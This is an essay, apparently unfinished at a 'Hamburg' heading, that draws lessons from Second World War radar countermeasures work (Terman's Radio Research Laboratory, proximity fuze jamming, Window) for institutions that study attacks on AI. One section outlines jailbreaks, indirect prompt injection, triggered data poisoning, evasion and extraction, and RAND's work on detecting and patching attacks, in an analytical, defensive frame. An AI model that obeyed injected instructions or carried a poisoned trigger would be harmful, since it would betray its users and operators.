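# Lessons from electronic warfare for institutions that study attacks on AI systems

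## What a countermeasure is, in radar and in AI

In electronic warfare, armed forces try to use radio waves and other electromagnetic signals for their own radars and radios and to stop the other side from doing the same. Tom Stefanick, in a chapter of Rugge's *The Global Race for Technological Superiority* (2019), describes how the US military divides the work: attack, which includes jamming and deceiving the enemy's equipment; protection, which keeps one's own equipment working; and support, which includes finding the enemy's transmitters. Radar has been central to electronic warfare since about 1940, and laboratories, test ranges and intelligence staffs have worked on it, with interruptions, ever since.

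A countermeasure is a technique or device that stops an opponent's system from working as intended. A counter-countermeasure is a change the system's owners make to restore its function once they know about the countermeasure.

AI models also fail under attack. Some inputs make a chatbot give answers its developer trained it to refuse, and instructions hidden in a web page can divert an AI agent from its user's task. Companies, universities and governments now study such attacks, but the field is young and nobody has settled what a permanent institution for it should look like. Radar researchers faced a related problem eighty years ago. Their experience may or may not be useful here, depending on how similar the two kinds of countermeasure are, and comparing them requires first explaining some radar.

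### How a radar finds a target, and how to stop it

A radar sends out a short pulse of radio energy. If the pulse hits an aircraft or other solid object, some of it bounces back to a receiver tuned to the same frequency. The delay gives the distance, because radio waves travel at the speed of light. An echo that arrives a thousandth of a second after the pulse left comes from an object 150 km away. The direction of the echo gives the bearing and height, and the change from one echo to the next gives the speed. Kuehl (1992), in *The Radar Eye Blinded*, a history of the US Air Force's early electronic warfare, writes that designers choose frequencies by purpose. Early-warning radars often use lower frequencies, which are less precise but harder to jam, and radars that aim guns use higher ones.

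A radar echo is very faint by the time it returns, so the receiver has to be extremely sensitive, and jammers exploit that sensitivity.

Noise jamming, the cruder method, floods the radar's frequency with meaningless energy so that the receiver cannot pick out the echo. Deception jamming sends signals that look like real echoes but carry false information. *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO* (Bronk, 2025) describes digital jammers that transmit slightly altered versions of the radar's own signal, so that the radar shows the wrong range or position. Other devices make one aircraft look like many. Deception needs much less power than noise, but the equipment is harder to build and its designers need to know a good deal about the particular radar.

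Chaff needs no transmitter. It consists of thin metal strips, cut to suit the wavelength of the enemy radar, which an aircraft drops in bundles. A few pounds can fill a radar screen with thousands of echoes, though wind disperses the cloud and moisture changes how well it reflects. For stealth, designers shape and coat the aircraft itself so that it returns a very weak echo.

### The range at which jamming fails

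Noise jamming has an inherent limit when an aircraft uses it to hide itself, and a few lines of algebra show where that limit is. The US Navy's standard reference, Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012), gives the same derivation with a few more terms.

Suppose the radar transmits a power Pr, and its antenna concentrates that power towards the target by a factor G, called the gain. At a distance R the energy has spread over a sphere of area 4πR², so each square metre at the target receives PrG/(4πR²). The target reflects as if it caught everything falling on an area σ and scattered it equally in all directions. Engineers call σ the radar cross-section. The reflected energy then spreads over a second sphere on the way back, and the echo reaches the radar with a strength per square metre of

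S = PrGσ / (4πR²)²

The jammer sits on the target and has its own power Pj and gain Gj. Its signal makes the journey only once:

J = PjGj / (4πR²)

Both signals enter the radar through the same antenna, so the antenna's size cancels when one divides the second by the first:

J/S = 4πPjGjR² / (PrGσ)

The echo fades with the fourth power of distance and the jamming only with the square. Far away the jammer wins easily. As the aircraft closes in, its advantage shrinks, until at some distance the echo shows through. This is the burn-through range. Solving for R gives

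R² = (J/S) × PrGσ / (4πPjGj)

where J/S now stands for the smallest ratio of jamming to echo that still hides the target. The formula assumes that all the jamming falls within the band of frequencies the receiver accepts.

Suppose a radar has Pr = 100 kW and G = 1,000, an aircraft has σ = 10 m², and a jammer has PjGj = 100 W. If the jamming hides the aircraft whenever it is at least as strong as the echo, the threshold is J/S = 1. Then R² is 10⁹ divided by about 1,257, or roughly 796,000 m², and R is about 890 m. Counting antenna gain, the radar has a million times the jammer's power, but it cannot find the aircraft beyond that distance.

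Real radars do better than this. According to *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack*, a US Air Force Academy course text, a modern radar that also measures the target's motion can hold a usable track when the jamming is about ten times stronger than the echo. Setting J/S = 10 moves burn-through out to 2.8 km. Without the radar's exact frequency, a jammer may also spread its power over a band ten times wider than the receiver's, so that only about a tenth of it falls within the receiver's band. Together, the two effects put burn-through at 8.9 km.

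Kuehl reports a 1949 test in which a B-29 bomber with a 25-watt jammer stayed hidden from a 750,000-watt radar until it was about 15 miles away. The radar detected the bomber much farther out than in the worked example, but a B-29 is a large target, and the jammer spread its power over five megahertz, so some of it probably fell outside the receiver's band.

If a stealthier design cuts the aircraft's σ from 10 m² to 1 m², burn-through in the original example falls from 890 m to about 280 m, a factor of 3.2, because R varies with the square root of σ. Without jamming, the gain is much smaller. The radar then detects the target once the echo rises above the receiver's own background noise, and because the echo fades with the fourth power of distance, the detection range varies with the fourth root of σ. A tenfold smaller echo therefore cuts the range by a factor of only 1.8, for example from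 180 km to about 100 km. Designers have to shrink the echo sixteenfold to halve the detection range, so stealth is an inefficient way to reduce it on its own and is more effective when combined with jamming.

All of this applies to a jammer carried by the target. When an aircraft jams from a safe distance to cover others, its jamming gets no stronger at the radar as they approach, while their echoes grow quickly.

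### One turn of the cycle

Burn-through happens without either side changing anything, but most of the history of electronic warfare consists of changes one side made in response to the other's. This repeated sequence of defeat and repair is the measure–countermeasure cycle, and each turn of it has four steps.

The owners of a system first have to notice that it has failed. Noise jamming is easy to notice because it fills the screen with clutter. Deception leaves a clean, plausible picture, so operators may discover it only through their losses. Even attackers who use noise have reason to be discreet, because too strong a signal can switch some radars into special anti-jamming modes, according to the Navy's handbook.

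Next, someone has to find the cause. A blank or misleading screen could mean a broken part, bad weather or an enemy, and analysts need recordings of the signals involved to tell these apart. Bronk describes how hard it is to isolate those signals in a crowded spectrum, and how analysts store what they learn in threat libraries, the databases that equipment uses to recognise hostile signals.

Then engineers devise a fix. If the enemy has put all its jamming power on one frequency, the radar can move to another. Finally, units in the field have to receive the fix and the training to use it. The enemy then notices that its jamming has stopped working and starts on the same four steps. It may retune its jammers to follow the radar, or spread its power over the whole band, which puts less of it on the radar's frequency.

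*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes a recent example from Ukraine, where Russian jamming broke the radio link between Ukrainian drones and their pilots. In response, pilots picked out the target while the drone was still beyond the jammers' reach, then handed control to an image-recognition model that steered using only the camera picture. The last stretch of the flight used no radio link, so there was none for the jammers to break. More expensive weapons had locked onto images since the 1970s, but an American start-up and a Ukrainian manufacturer put the technique into mass-produced drones, so the fourth step was a large part of the achievement.

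### The main attacks on AI models

In AI, a countermeasure is an attack that makes a model or agent fail or misbehave. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, provides a common vocabulary for these attacks. Five classes of attack come up most often.

- A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user.
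- In a prompt injection the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, and these divert the agent from its user's task. Vassilev and colleagues call this the indirect form. It is possible because the trusted instructions and the untrusted material reach the model together.
- Data poisoning takes place during training. The attacker inserts or alters some of the examples from which the model learns, sometimes so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.
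- Evasion leaves the model alone and changes what it is looking at. Researchers have altered stop signs so that a vision model read them as speed limits.
- Extraction recovers information that the owner meant to keep private, either about the model's design and parameters or about the data in its training set.

Some of these attacks have obvious counterparts in radar. Evasion does to an image classifier roughly what stealth and deception do to a radar. Extraction is closer to electronic intelligence, the collection of information about enemy radars from their signals, because the model keeps working while the attacker learns about it. Poisoning fits the comparison poorly because it happens during training, while jammers are normally used against radars the enemy has finished building.

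A larger difference is that AI has no counterpart to the burn-through formula. An engineer who knows the power, gain and cross-section can calculate before a flight roughly where a jammer will stop protecting an aircraft. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning methods have no comparable guarantees. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack technique may defeat them. They therefore have to rely on testing for much of what radar engineers can calculate from physics.

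### Two aims that share a vocabulary

People study attacks on AI for two purposes. One is to find the weaknesses in their own side's models before somebody else does, which is the job of a red team. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI may be the most important AI battlefront* is mostly about this defensive problem: US security agencies used to worry about an adversary stealing their data, and now also have to worry about one manipulating how their machines interpret it.

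The other purpose is to defeat an opponent's models. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece, calls for a doctrine of "AI counter measures" against China's military systems. Its proposals range from polluting language models to attacking computer hardware with radio-frequency weapons. Grossman and US National Security Agency strategist Goldman also define analytic superiority to include degrading or denying an adversary's ability to use its models.

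Red teams and military units that attack enemy models do much of the same technical work, but what they find should be handled differently. A red team wants the developer to learn about a flaw quickly, while a military unit wants to keep the enemy from learning about a flaw it could then fix. These aims conflict most when both sides' models have the same flaw.

### RAND's comparison with the radar war

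Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation that works extensively for the US government, have already compared attacks on AI with electronic warfare. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues asked whether an enemy could realistically hide from American AI systems that search images, radar pictures and intercepted speech. They note that the US military has previously adopted technology it knew an adversary could defeat, and they propose the radar and radio contest of the Second World War as a reference point.

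They conclude from it that speed matters in recognising that the enemy has defeated a capability, removing that capability from the battlefield, and issuing a replacement. Removal is easy to overlook, but a radar that shows false targets, or a model that gives false answers, can do more harm than having none at all if people keep trusting it.

They then fit AI into the observe–orient–decide–act loop, a military model of decision-making under pressure, and give rough times for its stages. Developing a patch or new tactics takes days to weeks. A software update can go out in hours, and training people takes weeks. They give no figure for detection, which is "highly variable" and depends on luck, how often somebody makes spot checks, and statistical alerts.

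Zhang and colleagues argue that once a defender has spotted an attack, updating the model against that specific example is often trivial. One of their simulations supports this. They trained a model to find vehicles in radar images, and it scored 57 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. The score fell to 32 when they added the bright reflection of a small metal reflector to the centre of each vehicle, and recovered to 56 after they retrained the model on such images.

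The word "specific" is an important qualification, however. The retrained model had learned to cope with one sort of reflector in one position, and a larger one might still have hidden everything. The study also dealt with systems that classify images and sounds, and its hopeful conclusion about repair may not apply to language models, where an attacker can keep trying new wordings with little effort. Its advice to keep model parameters and training data secret also seems less effective than one might hope, since in the team's own trial on a simple image classifier, attackers who lacked both did nearly as much damage as those with full access.

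The emphasis on detection seems better founded. An attack meant to hide something succeeds by going unnoticed, and even a patch that takes only hours to install doesn't help defenders who don't know they need it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend what they call responsive AI support, meaning staff who watch deployed models for patterns of failure and can quickly tell when a system is under attack. One of the attacks they considered would require the enemy to paint a pattern the size of a football field to fool a distant camera. They reason that the enemy is unlikely to keep repainting the pattern if defenders can spot it within a few days.

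## A wartime laboratory for defeating radar, 1942–1945

On 12 February 1942 two German battle cruisers, the *Scharnhorst* and the *Gneisenau*, steamed through the English Channel in daylight on their way home from France. As they came within range of the British coastal radars, German jamming stations on land all switched on at once. The radar operators saw the clutter on their screens but reported it as equipment failure or local interference, and their commanders did not realise what it meant until it was too late. Price (1985), in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, explains that many of the best operators, who had met German jamming in 1940, had since gone to the Mediterranean. Their replacements had never seen heavy jamming.

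On the same day, Frederick Terman, a Stanford professor of electrical engineering, started work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on a laboratory for defeating German and Japanese radar. The US Navy had called the first meeting about it on 11 December 1941, four days after Pearl Harbor. Before the end of the month, the National Defense Research Committee, which paid civilian scientists to do war research, had taken on the project and Terman had a job offer. The committee set aside $300,000 for the first six months.

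Nobody told Terman what to build. When he asked the second in command of the neighbouring Radiation Laboratory what countermeasures the country needed, the answer was "we don't know. That's what we hired you for." Terman later recalled that his engineers had no idea whether jamming a radar took half a watt or 500 watts.

### Why the attackers had their own laboratory

The new organisation took the name Radio Research Laboratory to hide what it did. It began inside the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed American radars, but its founders always meant this to be temporary. In June 1942 it moved into a wing of Harvard's Biological Laboratory, about a mile away.

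Most of Terman's staff could visit the Radiation Laboratory to learn about the latest radars, but only a few of the radar builders could enter Terman's laboratory. According to Price, this was because people designing jammers needed intelligence about enemy equipment and people designing radars did not. The founding papers, which Price reprints, also argue for keeping the laboratories separate for secrecy and because their work was different. Karl Compton, MIT's president and a member of the committee, didn't want too much of the committee's research in any one institution, but he wanted Terman's laboratory close enough for its staff to keep working easily with the radar builders.

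Price argues that people who build radars are bad at defeating them, a claim none of these papers makes. The argument is based on British trials in 1938 and 1939. The engineers who had developed Britain's coastal radars also tested them against jamming, and concluded that a good operator could track aircraft through any jamming an enemy was likely to use. After talking to people on the edges of the programme, Price formed the impression that the testers had kept the jamming weak enough for the radars to keep working. They had a motive, since too convincing a demonstration of jamming might have ended the programme's funding. But hardly anyone else knew that radar existed, so no one else could have run the tests.

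This is an impression rather than a documented finding, but a story from the Radiation Laboratory supports it. One of its new radars stopped working every afternoon at four o'clock. Winfield Salisbury and a colleague traced the fault to an amateur radio operator at MIT, whose speech was getting into the receiver. At the meeting that followed, people wanted to silence the operator. Salisbury suggested a vote of thanks instead, and asked how long the radar would survive in service if an amateur could stop it. The others reluctantly agreed to leave the operator alone and improve the receiver. Salisbury soon became one of the first two engineers to transfer to Terman's laboratory.

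Britain's experience suggests that countermeasures work did not have to be separated from radar design. Robert Cockburn's countermeasures group was well ahead of the Americans, although it worked inside the Telecommunications Research Establishment, which also designed radars. In 1940 the group built jammers to counter the radio beams that guided German bombers to their targets. By 1942 it was a distinct team working against an active enemy, which may have mattered more than having a separate building.

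### What Terman brought back from England

Terman spent about six weeks in England in the spring of 1942 and learned that the Germans relied mainly on two types of radar. Freya, on 125 MHz, gave early warning, and Würzburg, on 560 MHz, aimed anti-aircraft guns and searchlights. He also brought back Cockburn's analysis of noise jamming.

Noise jamming is the cruder method, but it still had to be invented. Earlier jammers sent out pulses that looked like a picket fence on the radar screen, and a trained operator could follow an aircraft through the gaps. Cockburn realised that an aircraft's echo only just stood out from the receiver's random background noise, so adding more noise would hide all but the strongest echoes and leave no gaps. The Americans adopted the principle for their own jammers.

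Terman divided his engineers into four groups. John Byrne's group worked on Mandrel, a jammer for use against the Freya radar, and Bob Sorrel's group worked on Carpet, a jammer for use against the Würzburg radar. Don Sinclair's group built receivers to find enemy radars and measure their signals. Clark Cahill's group looked for weaknesses in American radars.

Terman saw the work as engineering rather than physics. He could not take people from other war work, so he hired former students and asked each new recruit to suggest others. Compton had expected a staff of 50 to 75 within six to eight months, but by August there were more than 170.

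### Jamming the neighbours

One of the laboratory's first experiments was an attack on the Radiation Laboratory. The type of radar receiver involved mixes the echo with a signal from an oscillator inside the set, then amplifies the result at the difference between the two frequencies, called the intermediate frequency. An echo at 3,000 MHz and an oscillator at 2,970 MHz give an intermediate frequency of 30 MHz. A radar working at 3,100 MHz can use the same amplifier if its oscillator runs at 3,070 MHz.

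That was convenient for the designers, and every radar from the Radiation Laboratory had an intermediate frequency of 30 MHz, so they all shared a weakness. A strong enough 30 MHz signal that leaked into the amplifier would swamp the echo, and changing the frequency the radar transmitted on would not help.

Richard Raymond, who had just come from the Radiation Laboratory, told Price that the team then pointed an antenna at their neighbours and radiated 10 kilowatts on 30 MHz. In response, the radar builders redesigned their amplifier stages with good shielding. Raymond called this the new laboratory's first effect on the American war effort.

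The demonstration was somewhat unfair because an enemy transmitter would have been miles away and its signal far weaker on arrival. But the radio amateur had already caused the same fault, presumably with much less power, and shielding cost little compared with the losses from discovering the fault in battle. Terman's engineers could also stage the attack without guesswork because they had inside knowledge of the intermediate frequency.

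Cahill's group then put two radars on its roof and tried various kinds of jamming on them. One was the SCR-268, which the US Army used to direct searchlights and guns. Both radars were very easy to jam, and the group found little it could do about noise jamming. A weak, steady signal was also enough to overload one of the SCR-268's amplifiers. The group fixed this by adding a capacitor, which blocks a steady voltage and lets a changing one through. Mike Villard, a member of the group, believed that the Army eventually made this change to every set.

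The people who used radar were another weakness. Stanley Kaisel, another of the engineers, visited a US Navy headquarters and found that its radar staff knew nothing about jamming. With Terman's approval, he began adapting a naval training simulator to show what jamming looked like. Kaisel also admitted to jamming Boston's air-defence radars one night during an exercise without asking anyone, which Terman asked him not to do again. The searchlights stopped following their aircraft, wandered about and went out. Kaisel imagined the crews taking their equipment apart to find the fault, much as the British had looked for faults during the Channel dash.

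Some tests also had unplanned effects. In the 1945 Harvard Crimson article *Harvard Radio Research Lab Developed Countermeasures Against Enemy Defenses*, a student reporter wrote that researchers once accidentally jammed the Boston police radios for half an hour. On another occasion, long rolls of foil fell across an electric railway's power lines and stopped the trains.

Demonstrations sometimes prompted action when complaints had not. Late in the war, an Australian bomber carrying jamming equipment toured Allied radar sites in the south-west Pacific. At one important position in New Guinea, a single jammer blinded all six gun-control radars because the Army had tuned them within one megahertz of each other and placed them only a few miles apart. The operators had already complained that the radars were vulnerable, but senior officers gave priority to moving them and spreading out their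 frequencies only after seeing the jamming.

### Building jammers before anyone asked

Terman thought the laboratory had failed if the armed services had to ask it to start a project. The Carpet jammer, for example, was ready for production by the end of 1942, when nobody in the services had a requirement for it. American bombers in Europe flew only when clear skies were forecast over the target, so German gunners could aim by eye and jamming their radar would do little good. Lieutenant Colonel James McRae, who controlled procurement for the Army Signal Corps, ordered a hundred anyway, for around half a million dollars. According to Price, he did so on his own responsibility and could have been in serious trouble.

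*Electronics Warfare* (1945), the official history that the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy released to the public after the war, credits Army Air Forces headquarters. Both accounts agree that the order came before the requirement. In 1943 the bombers began using radar to bomb through cloud, and the German gunners then needed radar to aim at them. Two bomber groups first carried the Carpet jammer in October 1943, on a raid against Bremen, and suffered less than half the losses of the aircraft without it. One raid is weak evidence, and the official account does not give the number of aircraft, but by the end of the war every American heavy bomber in the strategic air forces carried at least two jammers.

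The Germans responded by making Würzburg radars that could change frequency. An average crew needed about a minute to retune within a band and four minutes to change bands, after which it could track for about three minutes before jamming blotted out the screen again. The Germans also had an attachment that helped crews detect aircraft through chaff, but it needed delicate adjustment after every change of frequency, so a crew that retuned to escape jamming lost its protection against chaff. American bombers used jamming and chaff together from December 1943. The Navy had stopped Terman's early chaff tests in 1942 to keep the technique secret.

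Working ahead of demand also produced equipment that nobody used. Bell Telephone Laboratories, under a contract from Terman's laboratory, developed jammers for enemy radio communications. The services didn't want them on any large scale because the Allies were reading coded German and Japanese messages, which jamming would have drowned out. The refusal frustrated the engineers considerably. The public learned of the codebreaking only long after the war.

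### Division 15 and the engineers in the field

By October 1942 the work had become too large for a single laboratory, and the National Defense Research Committee created Division 15 to run it. Guy Suits came from General Electric to head the division. He saw his job as getting Terman whatever Terman needed and managing the contracts elsewhere, including those with Bell. The Naval Research Laboratory continued its own projects and kept in touch.

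Some of the staff went overseas. From early 1943 engineers from Harvard joined Cockburn's group in England, and Division 15 later set up a branch laboratory beside it. In May 1943 Sinclair flew from North Africa in a B-17 bomber full of receivers, looking for German radars before the invasion of Sicily. He and the crew had rearranged the equipment after talking to British airmen who did the same job. On one flight they picked up radar signals they took to be from an approaching German night fighter, and used them to track it while the pilot dodged.

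The branch in England also investigated rumours. Bomber crews reported that searchlights followed them in daylight and that the anti-aircraft fire then became very accurate. They wondered whether the Germans had a radar that used light. Within a few weeks the engineers built a detector and flew it over Germany, but found nothing. The crews had most likely seen the sun reflecting off water while the gunners aimed by eye.

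In the Pacific, Kaisel worked with the B-29 bombers that attacked Japan. In April 1945 he reported on a trial of long foil strips against radar-controlled searchlights. Six aircraft carried the foil on a raid on Kawasaki. One did not return, four crews reported shaking off the lights several times each, and one crew reported failing in both its attempts. After that and an earlier trial with two aircraft, the commanding general approved the foil for general use. This was hardly a rigorous test, but it took only days and used the enemy's actual searchlights rather than a guess about them. Price writes that if the war had gone on into 1946, at least half of the laboratory's technical effort would have gone into helping units in the field.

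### The fuze that could not be jammed

A proximity fuze is a small radio set in the nose of an anti-aircraft shell. It detonates the shell near the target, whereas ordinary shells of the time exploded after a delay that gunners set before firing. Gunners in England needed an average of 156 shells with the new fuze to bring down a V-1 flying bomb, compared with about 2,800 ordinary shells.

The fuze sends out a continuous radio wave and picks up the reflection. Because the shell is approaching the target, the reflection comes back at a slightly higher frequency. The difference between the two is

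f(beat) = 2vf / c

where v is the closing speed, f the transmitted frequency and c the speed of light. For a fuze on 200 MHz closing at 600 metres per second, this comes to 800 Hz, which is a tone a person could hear. The fuze fires when the tone becomes strong enough. A jammer that produces a convincing tone can therefore make the shell explode early.

In December 1944 German troops overran an American ammunition dump that held large numbers of these shells. Army Air Forces headquarters worried that Germany would copy them and fire them at American bombers, so it asked the Army's Aircraft Radio Laboratory at Wright Field, in Ohio, for a countermeasure. Jack Bowers, an engineer there, told Price that he and his colleagues had worked on countermeasures for a long time but had never heard of the fuze. When they asked why nobody had already developed a jammer, they were told that the fuze's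 developers had run tests and concluded that nobody could jam it. Wright Field had a working jammer within two weeks.

The engineers adapted the APT-4, a powerful 150-watt jammer from Terman's laboratory that already covered the right frequencies. They added a motor that swept the signal up and down between 180 and 220 MHz, the range in which the fuzes worked. They then put several of the modified jammers in a B-17 and had an anti-aircraft battery in Florida fire live shells at it.

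To give the crew some protection, the gunners aimed slightly to one side, first by 1.7 degrees and later by 0.6. At a range of 20,000 feet, the smaller angle meant a miss of about 240 feet. Over around three months, the guns fired about 1,600 shells, one at a time. Many burst well below the aircraft. Some almost reached its height before exploding, because the jammer had taken too long to sweep through their frequency. The testers concluded that jamming could significantly reduce the fuze's effectiveness. Price gives no percentage, and the trial could not show how a bomber would have fared against a whole battery, because the guns fired single shells aimed to miss.

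In *Proximity Fuse Jamming*, an undated memoir, Salisbury writes that Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, and the physicist Alfred Loomis called him in soon after he joined Terman. Merle Tuve, who led the development of the proximity fuze, was telling the services that nobody could interfere with it. Bush and Loomis thought that any electronic device could be jammed with enough effort, and they wanted to know how much effort the fuze would take before an enemy did. They also thought that the services would never use the fuze if they heard it had a weakness, so Salisbury was to report only to the two of them and keep his results from the military.

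Salisbury's jammer varied its signal at roughly the beat frequency. In a firing test in North Carolina, shells that normally went off 30 or 40 feet above the ground, on their way down, went off at about 4,000 feet. Tuve blamed a bad batch. Salisbury turned the jammer off, and the next shells went off at about 30 feet. According to Salisbury, Tuve still intended to report that a few samples were defective.

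Salisbury adds that the capture of the shells set off a rush to build 200 of his jammers, while Bowers described a new design from Wright Field. Both men were recalling these events long afterward, and it's hard to say how much the later jammer owed to the earlier one. If Salisbury is right, the two weeks are less impressive, since someone had already solved the problem. The secrecy is then harder to judge, because it had both benefits and drawbacks. It helped get a very effective weapon into service, and the Germans never used their captured shells to make their own. But it also meant that the engineers responsible for protecting American bombers started from nothing when the shells fell into enemy hands.

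### How many bombers did it save?

The Radio Research Laboratory had 810 staff at its peak in the summer of 1944, about 210 of them researchers. It spent $15 million in the four years before it closed. The services ordered $242 million worth of equipment it designed, and by October 1945 manufacturers had delivered 427,000 items worth $160 million. Excluding chaff, the delivered equipment was worth more than ten times what the laboratory spent.

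Price credits the laboratory with more than three-quarters of American countermeasures development. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy puts total American research spending in the field at about $35 million, which would make the laboratory's share of spending 43 per cent. Spending doesn't measure output directly, but Price's figure looks high.

The best-known claim about countermeasures is that they prevented the loss of about 450 American heavy bombers and 4,500 casualties. The official calculation covers September 1944 to May 1945, when bombers based in England flew 30,000 sorties through cloud against heavily defended targets. Anti-aircraft fire brought down 0.5 per cent of them, or 150 aircraft. The Board took German radar-controlled fire to be only 25 per cent as effective as it would have been without jamming. Without jamming, then, the losses would have been 150 ÷ 0.25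 = 600 aircraft, or 450 more.

The 25 per cent figure, on which everything else depends, came from interviews with captured Germans that Division 15's own staff carried out and wrote up. Fifteen Würzburg operators said how often they could track aircraft through jamming and chaff. Five said never, one said 80 per cent of the time, and the average was 30 per cent. Other witnesses put the remaining effectiveness between 10 and 33 per cent. Figures for the number of shells the guns needed per aircraft gave about 27 per cent. The investigators warned readers not to take the numbers at face value.

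If e is the fraction of the guns' effectiveness that remained under jamming, the number of bombers saved is 150/e − 150. This gives about 300 at 33 per cent and 1,350 at 10 per cent. The formula also assumes that radar-aimed guns caused all 150 losses, and that commanders would have kept sending the same missions at four times the loss rate. So 450 is a reasonable guess in the middle of a very wide range. The economic case is stronger. The Board valued the 450 aircraft at $150 million, about twice the cost of the programme against anti-aircraft radar, so the programme needed to save only about 225 to cover its cost. It saved that many if jamming cut the guns' effectiveness to 40 per cent or less, and nearly all the averages in the German evidence are below that.

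Price's footnote traces his own estimate of 400 to 450 bombers to the official publication of 1945, so the estimate isn't independent confirmation. Elsewhere in the thesis he calls that document "limited, superficial and mainly self-congratulatory". The Association of Old Crows, a professional association for electronic warfare, funded his research and helped him find the veterans he interviewed. Much of the laboratory's story therefore comes from people who were proud of it, through a historian their own association funded. That doesn't make his account wrong, and he says plainly that nobody can know which aircraft would have been lost.

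He also suggests that jamming saved about 200 B-29s over Japan, and calls this a "ball park" figure. The strongest evidence is that losses on night raids fell to 0.3 per cent after special jamming aircraft began to accompany the bombers in June 1945, from 3.3 and 5.6 per cent on two raids against Tokyo in late May. But Tokyo was not a typical target. On the night of 16 July, four groups of bombers attacked four smaller cities. Two groups had the special aircraft and two had only the jammers they carried themselves, and none lost a bomber.

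## Window, a countermeasure both sides withheld, 1941–1943

On his visit to England in the spring of 1942, Terman learned that the British were already testing what the Americans later called chaff. The British called it Window, and the Germans called it Düppel. All three countries tested it in secret, then held it back for fear that the enemy would copy it. The Royal Air Force first used it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, fifteen months after Britain's military chiefs had first approved it.

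### A strip cut to the right length

A radio wave passing a strip of metal pushes the electrons in it back and forth. If the strip is half a wavelength long, the electrons move from end to end in time with the wave, and the current builds up like the motion of a swing pushed at the right moments. The strip then sends out a strong wave, which the radar receives as an echo.

The Würzburg radar, which aimed German guns, worked at a wavelength of 53.6 cm, so the right length for a strip was half that, 26.8 cm. A falling strip can point in any direction, and its average radar cross-section is about 0.15 times the square of the wavelength, or 0.043 m². About 230 strips reflect as much as an aircraft with a cross-section of 10 m². If all the strips in a bundle of 2,000 separated, their combined cross-section would be 86 m².

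Churchill, in *The Hinge of Fate*, a volume of his war memoirs, describes the material as paper with metal on one side, like a chocolate wrapper. Anyone who picked up a strip could measure it and work out from its length which frequency it was meant for. The enemy needed only foil-backed paper and something to cut it with to copy Window, whereas copying an electronic jammer would have required a factory that could make the right valves.

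### Tests in three countries

Churchill writes that he put the idea to a government committee in 1937 at the prompting of the physicist Frederick Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell and the prime minister's chief scientific adviser. The experts were doubtful, and nobody tried it until early 1942, when a spectroscopist named Jackson, who had joined the air force, ran successful secret trials. Cherwell allowed British testing to continue, but only under strict secrecy.

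In July 1942 Winfield Salisbury tried the method near Boston for Terman's laboratory. He rolled foil by hand into cylinders about as thick as cigarettes and dropped them from an old B-18 bomber in front of a radar. According to Price, the US Navy ordered a halt and posted armed marines around the aircraft.

The halt applied only to flying, and the theoretical work went on. Terman asked L. J. Chu, an antenna specialist, to calculate how pieces of foil of various shapes scatter radio waves. Chu's report stayed in a safe for some months until Terman gave it to Fred Whipple, an astronomer on the staff. Whipple worked out from Chu's equations that a pound of foil reflects most when cut into thin strips of resonant length. The British had been using large oblongs whose size was unrelated to the wavelength. According to Price, they tested Whipple's strips, found that he was right, and ordered them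 in bulk. Churchill, however, presents the tuned strip as British work of 1942. Price's version comes from Terman, who, like Churchill, had some interest in the credit.

*Düppel considerations*, a web page on German radar history, summarises a German timeline that the page's compiler found among the papers of the historian Fritz Trenkle. On 19 January 1942, a conference of professors discussed how to counter the threat from metal strips. In another entry, dated 22 August 1941, an engineer named Hoffmann-Heyden points out that strips could jam radar. The compiler suspects that 1941 is a typing error for 1942, because the next entry is from October 1942.

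Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, personally banned further tests, according to Price. Churchill adds that officials seized all the papers and had orders never to mention the subject. Neither gives a date for the ban.

### The argument in London

Britain's Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942, thinking mainly of the radars that aimed German guns. An American representative had wanted wider consultation, because a device that favoured attackers might endanger the Panama Canal. Then Cherwell pointed out that Window would also affect the radar carried by night fighters, including British ones, and the Chiefs withdrew their approval. In the British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, Webster and Frankland (1961) call this decision surprising, because the German bomber force was shrinking and Britain's was growing.

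The secret was already leaking through airmen's gossip, and Window had even inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials decided to spread a rumour that the trials had failed. On 24 October 1942 an intelligence report called it "certain" that the Germans fully understood the principle, and Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser, thought this settled the argument in favour of using Window. But Tizard was absent when the commanders met on 4 November. Sholto Douglas, the head of Fighter Command, still feared for his night fighters, and Bomber Command's representative did not press for Window. Webster and Frankland find it hard to explain why Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, showed so little interest.

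By March 1943 the Air Staff attributed 70 per cent of bomber losses to night fighters, and thought that about half of those fighters depended on radar. It expected Window to save 35 per cent of the aircraft the enemy was shooting down, or 1.7 per cent of all sorties. Webster and Frankland criticise the estimate for assuming that fighters and guns deprived of radar would achieve nothing.

At a meeting on 2 April the commanders agreed to recommend first use on 1 May. They also learned that manufacturers were making too little Window and cutting it to the wrong size. An automatic launcher was eighteen months away, so a member of each crew would have to throw the bundles out by hand. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed the date again, to protect the coming invasion of Sicily.

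Churchill dates the decision to a staff conference on 22 June 1943, where he and the heads of Bomber and Fighter Command agreed to use Window as soon as German imitation could no longer harm the operations in Sicily. Webster and Frankland, who cite the minutes, describe a further conference on 15 July, five days after the landings began. The two accounts are compatible if the June meeting approved Window in principle and the July meeting set the date.

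At the July meeting Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still objected. He worried about the strain on people who had lived through the bombing of 1940–41 and wanted to take the matter to the War Cabinet. Charles Portal, the head of the air force, answered that the German bombers were "weak, badly trained and fully extended". Churchill said the question was too technical for the Cabinet and took personal responsibility for the decision. Bomber Command could start using Window on 23 July.

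### Hamburg

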